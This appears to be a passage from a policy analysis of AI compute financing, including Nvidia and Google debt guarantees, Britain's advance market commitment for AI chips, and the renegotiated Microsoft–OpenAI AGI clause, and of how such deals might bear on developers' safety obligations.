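OpenAI has discussed a much larger deal, in which Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion of debt for a data-centre campus in Ohio, according to Capacity's *How Google's $150bn Anthropic chip deal reshapes AI finance*. *Anthropic, OpenAI fight for compute* adds that OpenAI would buy Nvidia chips in return and that the total debt could reach $500 billion. Both describe talks, so this is not yet a commitment.

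Private guarantors take these risks because they get something in return. Nvidia and Broadcom sell more chips, and Google received a stake in TeraWulf, a cryptocurrency-mining company, for guaranteeing one of its data centres. Google could owe up to $44 billion if every lease it has backed defaulted, but its balance sheet shows only $815 million of this, according to The Decoder. A state could similarly hide the cost of its guarantees from its budget. It could ask for stronger safety obligations in exchange, but a developer that could get a guarantee from Nvidia without them would probably choose Nvidia's.

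### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

The British government announced an advance market commitment in November 2025 to spend up to £100 million on AI hardware from British companies. It promised to be a first customer for chips that met set performance standards, and compared this to its advance purchases of Covid vaccines. Companies would have a prospective buyer while they developed their products, but would have to find the money to reach the standard.

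The condition is easier to enforce than a promise of safe behaviour, because the government can test a chip before paying for it. The government also doesn't yet depend on the companies, so rejecting a bad product would cause little disruption. An agency could similarly pay for a model only after an independent laboratory had tested it. But the British scheme supports hardware makers, and its standards cover chip performance, so it gives no direct evidence on whether an AI developer would keep a safety obligation to win a purchase.

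### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

A negotiation over computing can also become a negotiation over safety terms. OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft excluded from Microsoft's licence any artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. The exclusion limited what Microsoft could do with the most powerful systems, much as a use restriction limits a government, but it also had great commercial value.

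Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, with what the companies call "appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing business first.

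The panel may be an improvement, since OpenAI can no longer decide a question in which it has a large financial interest. But Microsoft also gained access to systems that the old clause would have kept from it. The announcement doesn't explain which concessions were exchanged for which, and OpenAI also needed Microsoft to agree to a corporate restructuring at the time. OpenAI was the one promising to pay for computing, so it would be especially wrong to conclude that it gave up the AGI clause to get it. But the case shows that the largest computing commitment between the two companies and the clause on their most powerful models could be negotiated together. A state that supplied or guaranteed computing could end up in similar talks each time the developer needed more.

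Money from outside the contract can also affect whether a company claims to have reached AGI. Amazon reportedly made $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI conditional on the company either going public or achieving AGI (The Decoder, *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly*, 2026). That would give OpenAI a reason to claim AGI early if it couldn't go public, which makes it more useful to have an outside judge decide whether AGI has been achieved.

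When that investment was announced in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their partnership would not change "in any way" and that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same, but they rewrote the contract two months later. Chivers (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* that the new terms cap the revenue the companies share and make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. Under the October terms, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI, so a cap reduces how much money could depend on the panel's decision.

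OpenAI had reportedly missed internal revenue targets, and Chivers suggests that it may have reopened its contract with Microsoft to shore up its revenue. This is closer to what a revenue guarantee is meant to prevent than the Pentagon dispute is. But the reported changes concerned money and exclusivity, and Microsoft had its own reasons to agree to them.
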